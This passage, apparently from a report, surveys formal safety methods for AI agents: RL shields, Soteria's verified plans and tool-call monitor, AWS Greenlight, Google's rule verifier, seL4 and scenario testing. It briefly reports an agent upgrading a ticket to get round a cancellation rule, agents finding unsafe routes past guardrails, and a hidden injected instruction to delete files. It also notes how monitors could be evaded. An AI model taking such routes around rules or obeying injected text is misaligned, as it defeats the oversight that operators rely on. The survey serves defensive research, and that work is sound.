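∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The second line means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds, and the third line is the same rule for a valve that has just opened.

Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in and none flow out, and the tank reaches 100. The agent cannot prevent this, so the procedure removes the state. The next round removes states with 96 litres or more and two seconds left, because the level could reach 98 with one second left. Opening a closed valve at 94 litres could lead to one of these states. The agent can still keep the valve closed at 94 litres, so that state stays in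 the winning region, but the shield blocks "open" there and allows it only at 93 litres or less.

The same reasoning applies when the tank is nearly empty. Up to 3 litres can flow out before the agent may reopen a closed valve, so it may close the valve only when the tank holds at least 4 litres. The combined game has 602 states, and a desktop computer produced the shield in under a second.

The shield blocks opening the valve at 94 litres because the model doesn't rule out an overflow. Opening it would often do no harm, since the inflow might be slow or someone might be running a bath. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields never block more than is necessary given the model. For every blocked action, there is an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which that action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove.

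### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. The agent in effect acts in a new MDP without the unsafe actions. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs will also converge on this one, provided the agent can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's.

A *post-posed* shield checks each action after the agent chooses it and replaces the action if it is unsafe. It requires no changes to the agent's software and works even if the agent has finished learning. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn from a correction. The designer can punish the agent for the unsafe action or credit that action with whatever reward the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues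 warn that unsafe actions can remain in the final policy under either option, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent can learn about all the rejected actions in a single step. Besides Seaquest, shields were tried in four small environments.

| Environment | What the shield prevents | Time to compute the shield | Result |
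|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Crashes, and more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Only unshielded robots had episodes with negative reward |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only a shielded robot that ranked three actions, with no penalty for corrections, found the best path |
| Car circling a block | Crashes into walls | 2 seconds | The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training; the shielded car never crashed and learned faster |
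| Water tank | Overflow, running dry and switching too soon | Under 1 second | All agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

These results show that a shield does not have to slow learning. A shielded agent wastes no episodes on crashes, and each correction gives it extra information. But all four environments were simple simulations, and the models of the two grids were exact.

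Later experiments support the warning about leaving the shield on. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, then compared the final policies without a shield. Shields had improved performance during training in every case, but in most experiments the policies learned behind a shield were less safe than those learned without one. This happened even when agents received a negative reward for each blocked action. An agent whose shield is switched off after training may therefore be more dangerous than one that never had a shield.

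### Masking, replacing and projecting

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods of this kind by what they do to the agent's actions. *Masking* lets the agent choose only among safe actions, as a preemptive shield does. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be a random choice or the output of a failsafe controller. *Projection* swaps it for the closest safe action:

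minimise distance(*a*, *â*) over all actions *â* verified as safe

where *a* is the action the agent wanted. If a car's agent asks for a 30-degree turn and only turns of up to 20 degrees are safe, projection gives 20 degrees. Random replacement gives any angle in the safe range, and a failsafe controller might brake.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and stabilising a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. All the methods relied on the same set of safe states, which the researchers had computed from a model with bounded disturbances.

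No protected agent violated the safety property. Without protection, agents trained with three of the five algorithms (TD3, SAC and the continuous version of PPO) had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 when they flew the drone. The discrete version of PPO had a rate of zero without protection, so some agents learn to fly safely on their own, but the developer could only have found this out by letting them crash in training.

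Replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened less than the other methods. With SAC, random replacement changed 5 percent of the drone's actions, while projection changed 52 percent. Projection intervened more partly because it puts the drone at the edge of what is safe, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors can also make the optimisation problem unsolvable, so projection needs a backup. Masking is easy with a few separate actions, but for continuous actions Krasowski and colleagues had to approximate the safe actions by a box, which can exclude many of them. Even so, masking gave the best result for TD3.

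A small penalty for each correction usually helped. For the continuous version of PPO with random replacement, it reduced the share of changed actions from 23 to 10 percent and raised the average reward from −0.39 to −0.28. It made no such difference for TD3. The methods were tested on only two simple balancing tasks, so the results can't show which is best in general. The safety guarantee is the same for all of them because it comes from the set of safe states, so a developer can choose between them on performance and convenience.

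Replacement also allows the backup controller to improve over time. *Revel*, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) present in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, combines a neural network *f* with a simple controller *g*. A set of states *φ* serves as the invariant that proves *g* safe. In state *s*, the combined agent does the following:

if *P*#(*s*, *f*(*s*)) ⊆ *φ*, take action *f*(*s*); otherwise take action *g*(*s*)

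Here *P*# gives every state that could follow an action in the worst case. The verifier only has to analyse where the neural network's proposed action could lead, not the network itself. Anderson and colleagues argue that a shield fixed before training can restrict exploration unnecessarily, because it isn't adjusted to what the agent has learned. Revel therefore alternates between training the network and fitting a new simple controller that imitates it, with a new safety proof each time. In their tests on continuous control problems, this produced better policies than a fixed shield did.

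### Shields that allow some risk

The game-based method can't produce a useful shield for the corridor robot. A fall is possible at either speed, so the environment can win from every position before the far end, and no action qualifies as safe. A *probabilistic shield* instead blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action *a* in state *s* as

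risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from *s*′)

The sum covers all possible next states *s*′. The definition assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after this action. If the risk of every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one.

Suppose the corridor's owners set the threshold at 0.02, their limit for a whole crossing. At the start, a slow step has a risk of 0.012, counting the five slow steps that follow. A fast step has a risk of 0.028, so the shield blocks it. With two cells to go, a fast step would finish the crossing at a risk of exactly 0.02, so the shield allows it. A robot that takes four slow steps and then a fast one therefore has a total risk of 0.028, above the owners' limit, even though the shield allowed every step.

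This happens because the threshold applies to each decision separately, so an agent can use the full allowance more than once. A threshold of 0.015 would solve the problem here because it blocks every fast step and allows every slow one. The right threshold is harder to find in a larger environment. Owners who want a guarantee for the whole run should also check the final policy with a model checker.

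Pranger and Könighofer mainly aim to make shields practical. Until now, most developers of learning agents have lacked both convenient software for computing shields and the skills to write the environment models. The researchers' library TempestPy computes a shield within an ordinary Python training program. A second library, MiniGridSafe, provides grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile characters. It automatically translates each world's definition into an environment model, so the model matches the simulated world by construction.

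In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a slippery cliff beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping down the slope. Pranger and Könighofer trained it with a shield, at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and without one, averaging the results over five runs. With either threshold, the agent kept its distance from the lava, earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training, which its reward alone would not have shown.

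In another experiment, an adversary patrolled the grid on a fixed route, but the model treated it as an opponent that could move in the worst possible way. The threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, which caught it more and more often as training went on.

The software stores every state of the model individually, so it works only for small environments. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the work of analysing every combination of state and action in advance grows exponentially with the number of variables. They instead compute the shield while the agent runs. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor doesn't need to choose a turn until it reaches the end. Before then, the shield can calculate the risk of each turn over the next *k* steps, accounting for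 everything other robots might do. It then blocks turns that are much riskier than the safest one, so the robot always has at least one turn available.

This saves a great deal of computation, but the analysis may not finish in time, so the robot must be able to wait. The shield can also allow an action that leads to a safety violation more than *k* steps later. In the water tank, a shield that looked only two seconds ahead would allow the valve to open at 95 litres. After two seconds the tank could contain 99 litres, and the valve would still have to stay open for another second. A longer horizon prevents such mistakes but takes more computing time.

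### The model that carries the guarantee

All of these methods assume a faithful model of the dynamics that matter for safety. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be *conformant*, meaning it must be a sound abstraction of the real system and allow for disturbances and gaps in the engineers' knowledge. They say provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable without such a model. Revel has the same requirement, since *P*# must include every state the real environment could produce.

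Suppose a pressure surge pushes 3 litres per second into the water tank, instead of the 2 the model allows. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the 100-litre tank may have to hold up to 102. The proof still holds, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the agent therefore wins the game automatically as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. Engineers can add a model monitor to detect the mismatch, but the valve may already be open by then.

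A more cautious model would have prevented this overflow. If it allowed for an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the shield would let the agent open the valve only when the tank held 90 litres or less. That restriction would do little harm here, but caution can do much more harm elsewhere. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a car with an overcautious shield might stand at the side of the road forever.

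The shield also depends on accurate information about the environment's current state. If the tank's gauge shows 90 litres when the tank holds 95, the shield will allow the agent to open the valve at a dangerous level. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require proof that an autonomous system's perception is correct within known error bounds. For a robot that relies on cameras, this could mean verifying a large neural network, although shields were meant to make that kind of work unnecessary.

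Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable. Whether an action is safe depends on the state of the environment, so any method that blocks unsafe actions needs some information about which actions are unsafe in which states. This is a good reply to critics who want safety during training without any prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that a small model will be enough. The model of the tank needs only a few variables because the tank's safety depends on the water level and the valve. A household robot can do harm in many more ways, so its model may have to cover most of the house.

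### Learning a model from experience

When no model exists, software can build one from the agent's experience. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, begin with a shield that allows every action. After every 1,000 training episodes, an algorithm called IOAlergia builds an MDP from records of what the agent did and observed. It first arranges the records as a tree of possible histories, then merges points in the tree whose futures look statistically alike. The records include only information relevant to safety, namely the type of ground under the agent and which neighbouring tiles are pits. The software then computes a new shield from the MDP, and the agent uses it for the next 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if its probability of avoiding a pit for two steps is at least 95 percent of the probability for the safest available action.

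The experiments covered 24 slippery grid worlds (three layouts in eight sizes), and each was repeated 30 times. In a zigzag layout with pits close to the direct route, shields made hardly any difference in the three smallest worlds. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while unshielded agents needed about twice as many. In the two largest, unshielded agents still couldn't reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. Shields also helped in the larger worlds of a layout with walls. In a layout with slippery shortcuts, they had almost no effect at any size, apparently because the agents could easily find safe routes without them.

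In the worlds with walls, the benefit was greatest where the learned model was much smaller than the world. This supports the argument that safety can depend on a small part of the environment. In the smallest of these worlds, the learned model was slightly larger than the world and gave no advantage.

The method no longer guarantees that the agent will never violate the safety property, because the agent has to fall into some pits before the model can contain any. Even then, IOAlergia converges to the true model only as the data grows without limit, and Tappler and colleagues have no guarantee for a model learned from finite data. In the largest zigzag world, some shielded agents still often fell into pits at the end of training.

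Actions the agent has never tried pose a further problem. During training, the shield treats them as harmless so that the agent can explore. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming instead that any untried action leads to a violation. This protects the finished agent from unknown actions, but the estimates for familiar ones can still be wrong. The approach therefore suits training in a simulator, or in a corridor with a net in the stairwell, where the first few falls do no damage.

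## The case for building software environments that match their specification

An engineer who models an airline's booking system can read the code to see how it behaves and change the code where it doesn't fit the model, whereas modelling a corridor means finding out how the floor behaves and possibly getting it wrong. Some researchers and companies therefore want to start with formal guarantees for agents that act only through software. ARIA made a similar choice when it turned towards cybersecurity.

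Several of the corridor robot's problems are smaller in such an environment. A reservation's status is a value in a database, so a checker can read it exactly, while a camera can misjudge a distance. The agent acts by calling *tools*, which are functions that developers have connected to it, such as "look up a reservation" or "issue a refund". Developers can also put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools that lets through only the calls they have approved. If the checkpoint is sound, the agent can't make any other call, whereas a forklift can drive into a warehouse even if the model doesn't include it.

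### Tool contracts

A *tool contract* states what must hold before a tool is called (the *precondition*) and what holds after the call if the precondition was met (the *postcondition*). *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool. Its precondition is that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and its postcondition is that the tool returns a confirmation number.

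Together, the tools' contracts form an environment model in which each tool call is an action. The model is usually nondeterministic, because a postcondition allows more than one result. For example, a tool that checks whether all the flights in a booking are still to come may return "true" or "false", and a proof about the agent has to cover both answers.

Developers who own a tool can try to prove that its code fulfils the contract, or they can have software check each result as it arrives. Soteria, which He and colleagues built, checks each result and stops the task if one contradicts a postcondition, because any proof that relied on the contract no longer applies. This kind of check, called a model monitor, is much easier to build for a booking system than for a physical condition such as a wet floor.

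### A rule about cancelling reservations

A contract covers one call at a time, but many company rules concern the order of calls. He and colleagues use the rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only after it has looked up the same reservation. In logic, the rule is

∀ *c*₁: Cancel(*x*). ∃ *c*₂: Lookup(*x*′). *c*₂ ≺ *c*₁ ∧ *x* = *x*′

For every call *c*₁ that cancels a reservation *x*, there must be a call *c*₂ that looks up a reservation *x*′. The symbol ≺ means that *c*₂ comes before *c*₁, and the last part requires the two reservations to be the same. Here is one sequence of calls that passes and one that fails:

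| Call | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup(RES123) | Lookup(RES456) |
| 2 | Cancel(RES123) | Cancel(RES123) |

In the second sequence, the lookup before the cancellation is for a different reservation, so no call can serve as *c*₂. The booking system would carry out both cancellations, because its interface doesn't enforce the airline's policy.

An agent could satisfy this rule by looking up the reservation and ignoring the result. A stricter rule in the same policy prevents that for one important fact, whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Before cancelling, the agent must call a tool that checks this, and the result must show that no flight has been flown. The first sequence in the table breaks the stricter rule.

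### How Soteria checks a plan

Soteria combines a proof before the task starts with a check on every call while the task runs. First, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a transition system in which each step makes at most one tool call and the results decide which step comes next. Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123. A first plan might look up the reservation, work out how many hours ago the customer booked it, and cancel it if the answer is 24 or less. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove three things about the plan:

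1. Every call meets its tool's precondition. Dafny has to prove Σ ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*, where Σ is everything the earlier postconditions and branches establish at this step, *g* is the condition for taking this branch, and *P* is the precondition of the next tool.
2. The plan cannot get stuck. In the example, "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every possible number of hours.
3. Every path through the plan obeys every rule. For this, Dafny works with a log of the calls on each path.

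The example plan fails the third check because it can reach the cancellation without checking whether any flights have already been flown. Dafny identifies the broken rule, and the language model rewrites the plan, with up to eight retries. To keep plans short, Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds, and treats each one as a single tool with its own contract. In one experiment, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with this library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. Soteria does not allow plans to loop back to an earlier step.

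The agent that carries out the plan is also a language model, and it may depart from the plan. A monitor compares each proposed call with the calls already made and blocks any that would break a rule. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 straight after the lookup, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent then makes the check, gets "true" and tries again, and the monitor allows the cancellation. Like a post-posed shield, the monitor needs no access to the agent's internals.

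Blocking individual calls cannot enforce every rule. One rule in the experiments requires an agent to read each file back after writing it. No single call violates this rule, since the agent could always read the file later. The rule can be enforced by requiring a proof that the plan reads each written file back on every path that ends in success.

### What the experiments found

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. Of these, 164 came from a simulated airline and a simulated online shop, where a language model played the customer. The other 43 were longer jobs with files, documents and terminals, from a benchmark called Toolathlon. The researchers wrote 98 rules, which took a few hours per benchmark. They compared Soteria with three other guardrails and with no protection, using four language models. Agents with Soteria never broke a rule. No other method kept more than 93 percent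 of tasks free of violations on any benchmark.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6, which completed the most tasks of the four models, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Completed, no protection | Completed without violations, no protection | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Online shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
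| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

The absence of violations is less surprising given that the monitor blocked anything that would have broken the rules, and the researchers scored the results with the same rules, some of which they corrected or added while auditing the results. The proofs about plans contributed little. In an airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, verifying the agents' plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10, and switching on the monitor reduced them to zero.

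The rise in completed tasks is more interesting, because people usually expect safety checks to reduce completion. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then gave up. In one shop task, it made eleven lookups for a simple exchange and then passed the customer to a human. Of the shop tasks that required a change, Opus made the change in only 57 percent without a plan. A plan gives the agent its next step, which helps even without a proof. For GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, an unverified plan raised the share completed without violations from 34 to 44 percent.

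Soteria's advantage over rival methods is less certain than the main results suggest. He et al. repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries. Soteria completed 50.8 percent of tasks on average, against 48.0 percent for AgentSpec, a guardrail that checks hand-written rules at runtime, and the confidence intervals overlap. Soteria still had no violations in any run.

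The overhead comes mainly from planning. In the customer-service tasks, Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer, which made airline tasks about four times as expensive with GPT-5.4-mini. Toolathlon needs only one plan per task, and running Opus there with Soteria cost less than half as much as running it without protection. The median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because agents spent less effort on unproductive calls.

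### Translating rules and enforcing them

All of these proofs are about formulas that somebody has to write. He and colleagues had a language model draft them from the company's written policy, then checked the drafts by hand, clause by clause. Such care is justified. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents, and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark where language models translated ordinary English into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning.

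Mistranslations are easy to miss because the formulas are usually well formed. For example, if a translator left *x* = *x*′ out of the cancellation rule, the formula would still be well formed, and Dafny could prove that a plan obeys it. But looking up any reservation would then satisfy the rule. A PDDL translation has to describe a whole planning problem, so models may do better on short rules about tool calls. He and colleagues don't report how many of their drafts needed correction.

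In their survey, Dantas and colleagues also describe a "verifier tax", the loss in task success that enforcement can cause. In a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, guardrails blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

Soteria's results suggest that agents can avoid much of this loss of completed tasks if they have a plan to return to. When He and colleagues added the monitor to agents that already had verified plans, the share of airline tasks completed rose from 54 to 60 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. On Toolathlon, though, Opus completed 30.2 percent of tasks without protection and 18.6 percent with Soteria, which looks like a smaller version of the same loss. We don't know how large the loss is in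 general. The figure of 5 percent comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest possible rating for certainty.

### Rule checking at AWS and Google

Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, already offers customers rules much like Soteria's. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a policy engine records the events of each session, checks the rules on every request and refuses any request that no rule permits. One of AWS's example rules lets an agent transfer money to an account only if a balance lookup has returned that same account within the past hour. The rule refers to the lookup's response, so a lookup still running doesn't count. This matters because agents often send several calls at once. As InfoQ (2026) points out, a rule that works for calls in sequence can fail when calls overlap.

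AWS writes these rules in a language called Dogwood. Its older language, Cedar, considers only the current request, which makes its rules easier to analyse. When a customer attaches Cedar rules to a gateway, the checkpoint that an agent's tool calls pass through, AWS analyses the whole set together and rejects it if rules conflict or permit something unintended. InfoQ reported in August 2026 that rules about earlier events could not be analysed this way, which is why AWS created a separate language for them.

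AWS Greenlight, which went into preview in December 2026, seems to close part of that gap. DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak* reports that Greenlight's rules are written in Dogwood. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson explains that Greenlight's solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. It also looks for permissions that are dangerous only in combination. For instance, an agent that can both read customer records and send email could leak the records.

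A language model drafts the rules from material the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), before customers approve a new rule, they can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent enforces the approved rules, so the agent cannot edit them. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow airline policies.

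Google's verifier checks the rules themselves, whatever agent or person they apply to. It works on the Common Expression Language (CEL), in which Google and many other cloud services write rules about who may do what. Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* describes the announcement, which Google's Sean Huh made on 18 August 2026. Huh's concern is that AI agents now write such rules, and that an agent might adjust a rule until it passes the existing tests but still fails on other inputs. The verifier uses Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to cover every possible input. In one example, an engineer assumes that every network request satisfies

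request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80

where || means "or". Any port from 81 to 1024 is a counterexample, including 443, which most encrypted web traffic uses. Tests with ports 80 and 8080 would both have passed.

### What the proofs cover and what the marketing suggests

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a much broader claim when he presented Greenlight. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he says the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. He is roughly right about rule-breaking for tool calls that pass through the gateway, but wrong about misinterpretation, because a language model translates the company's policy into logic and may misread it. Greenlight can prove the resulting rules are consistent but, as Dickson notes, not that they are the right rules.

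Garman also calculated that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step has only about a 35 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is closer to 0.37). But Greenlight only blocks mistakes that break a rule. An agent can still fail by booking the wrong one of two permitted flights, and it may never finish the task if Greenlight blocks one of its calls.

Shawn Bice of AWS describes the guarantee more carefully in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He says that if Greenlight finds no counterexample, this proves that the agent stays within its limits, but only for the rules and system that the customer has specified and modelled. He calls Greenlight one tool among several. According to Dickson, AWS's documentation also openly states the assumptions behind the analysis. The analysis assumes that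 tools do what they report, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. The permission check applies only to the gateway the customer names and doesn't rule out access through another. The analysis also leaves some questions unanswered.

These are the same kinds of assumption that the corridor robot's proof relied on. Nobody can ensure that every floor is dry, but a company can check or enforce most of the software assumptions. It can test the identity check, convert all spellings to one form and close the other gateways.

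### seL4 and HACMS

The best precedent for software built to fit a specification is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do nothing that its specification doesn't allow, which makes the specification a sound abstraction of the code. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. The team spent about 20 person-years on the original proof and assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct.

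DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such software on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. At the start, a red team took over a small quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its critical software with formal methods, and the red team could no longer find a way in. The next target was Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter that ran seL4. The red team had six weeks to attack it in 2015, and the engineers let them start with control of a section of the computer that ran non-critical software, such as the camera's. The attackers could do anything in that section, including wreck it, but they could not break out to disrupt the flight.

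HACMS is strong evidence for isolation, because skilled people attacked the property the proofs covered and failed. It is weaker evidence about attacks outside the model. A proof about the helicopter's software doesn't stop anyone from jamming its radio or sending it a false GPS signal, and researchers have found bugs in other verified software where a proof relied on a false assumption. The red team also didn't test whether the flight software made good decisions. An AI agent isolated in a similar way could not tamper with neighboring programs, but a useful agent also needs tools that affect the outside world, and isolation doesn't determine whether it uses them well.

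Cost used to be the main objection to building more software this way, but AI is weakening that objection. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how agents based on Gemini 4 Carbon verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote a formal model of the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system's processes. They then wrote 5.3 million lines of proof that the compiled program matches its specification, and flagged one percent of the code for people to review. Because the proof covers the compiled program, it doesn't assume that the compiler is correct, unlike seL4's original proof. It does assume that the agents' model of the processor is accurate.

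According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, the project took four weeks and covered only parts of the protocol. When DeepMind tried the method on older versions of Signal with known faults, the proofs failed, as they should. If proofs become this quick to produce, companies could verify the tools their agents use as well as the rules for using them. They could then prove that each tool's code fulfils its contract, which Soteria assumes.

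### What a contract leaves out

Even a verified tool can do harm when an agent uses it. A cancellation tool's contract might correctly guarantee that the reservation's status becomes "cancelled" without covering whether the passenger wanted to cancel, knew about the fee or has another way home. Bice's example of a rule for an airline's agent is that it must never leave a passenger stranded. But a gateway can only check tool calls, so engineers have to replace this rule with something like "cancel a flight only after confirming a seat on another one". An agent can obey that and still put the passenger on a plane that lands after the last train. Proving that nobody is stranded would require a model of passengers and trains, which brings back the difficulties of modelling the world outside the software.

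One of Soteria's test cases shows how wide this gap can be even inside a booking system. The airline's policy allows cancellation of any business-class ticket. An unprotected agent upgraded a customer's reservation to business class and then cancelled it. It received full marks on the benchmark because the database ended up in the expected state, though He and colleagues regard the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria's monitor would have stopped the agent because it never checked for flown flights. But the two cancellation rules only require a lookup that shows a business-class ticket and a check that no flight has been flown, so an agent could satisfy both by upgrading the ticket, looking it up again and making the check.

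Some rules cannbe expressed in logic. In CBINEWS, the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda contrasts a cap on refunds, which software can enforce, with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers, which people have to interpret. Google has a separate product for such cases, in which a language model checks each tool call against plain-English rules and the user's request. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a rule that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses inside the company. A formal rule can check the address, but deciding whether an email contains the results requires some understanding of the text. Google warns that the model's verdicts may vary and recommends using the product alongside other controls.

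General-purpose tools are also hard to describe in a contract. One of Soteria's rules for terminals forbids the command `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. A rule that only searched for that text would miss `rm -fr`, which does the same thing, and any short program that deletes files. A complete contract for a terminal would have to describe everything a computer can do.

Tools that read the open web have almost no contract. The most a developer can guarantee about a web search is that it returns some text, which may be false or contain instructions from an attacker. A developer can still prove that the agent's later actions follow certain rules, because the proof can cover any text the search might return. In another of Google's examples, a planning document contains hidden text that tells the agent to delete a folder of drafts, and a gateway that forbids deletions would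 stop this whatever the document said. But if the agent's job is to read the web and tell a customer what it found, a gateway cannot check whether the answer is true, because it has no contract to check the answer against.

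## The case for using formal environments to test rather than to prove

A developer who cannot write a contract for the open web can still build a few hundred fake web pages and test an agent on them. Some researchers think formal methods are most useful in this kind of testing. A simulator computes one run at a time, so it can include the agent's neural networks, the noise in its sensors and the bumps in the road. A proof has to cover all runs, so the modeller usually has to leave out such details, even though many real faults involve them. For example, the eight-state corridor model cannot reveal that the robot's camera overlooks glass doors, because it includes neither the camera nor the doors. On this view, a thorough search of a detailed simulator finds more real faults than a proof in a simple model, and a formal specification is valuable mainly because it makes the search systematic.

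### Why undirected testing is slow

Suppose an agent passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

For a target of one failure in a million trials, *n* is about three million, as in the earlier example of test miles. One failure raises *n* to about 4.7 million. If the developers change the agent's software, the tester may have to start again.

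Physical trials are far too slow for this. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), each run of a self-driving car on a test track took 10 to 15 minutes. Even at ten minutes each, three million runs would take 57 years of non-stop testing. A simulator that takes 30 seconds per run could finish in about a day on a thousand computers. But most of those runs would cover situations the car handles easily, and the bound would hold only for the simulated world.

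A tester can save most of this work by concentrating on difficult situations. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian who hesitates in the road on one trip in a thousand, and hits the pedestrian in one such encounter in a thousand. Random trips would produce one of these collisions per million trips, while a simulator that ran only these encounters would produce one per thousand runs. If an improved car then got through 3,000 encounters safely, the upper bound on its rate of these collisions would be one per thousand encounters, or one per million trips. The calculation requires knowing how often pedestrians hesitate, and it doesn't cover any other kind of collision.

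Testing that concentrates on difficult situations can also find faults that hardly matter. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one common fault that ordinary driving would soon have exposed. Zhao and colleagues conclude from their statistical models that neither testing in chosen scenarios nor testing by ordinary driving is always better. They also point out that a tester who has covered every category of scenario still doesn't know how much risk remains, or when to stop.

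### Scenario languages

A *scenario language* lets an engineer describe a family of situations in a short program. In Scenic, the program defines a probability distribution over scenes, which are arrangements of objects and agents. A toolkit called VerifAI picks scenes, runs each one in a simulator and scores the run against a property written in temporal logic. Sanjit Seshia, who helped develop both tools, had warned in 2016 that trying to prove properties of rush-hour traffic would produce too many spurious counterexamples to be useful.

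Fremont and colleagues wrote a Scenic program for a car that turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses. The pedestrian sets off between 7 and 15 seconds after the car does, walks 4 to 7 metres at 1 metre per second, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and walks on. The program draws each of these three numbers at random from its range and keeps everything else fixed. The safety property is

G(dist > 2.5 m)

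where *dist* is the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so 2.5 metres leaves little room.

The score of a run is its smallest value of *dist* minus 2.5 metres. If the car's closest approach is 5.95 metres, the run scores 3.45, and if it is 1.91 metres, the run scores −0.59. A search algorithm can use these scores to find safe runs that were nearly unsafe and try similar values next. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish a car that stops just short of the limit from one that stops three metres short. The search can start from counterexamples produced by a proof, as in work on aircraft collision avoidance.

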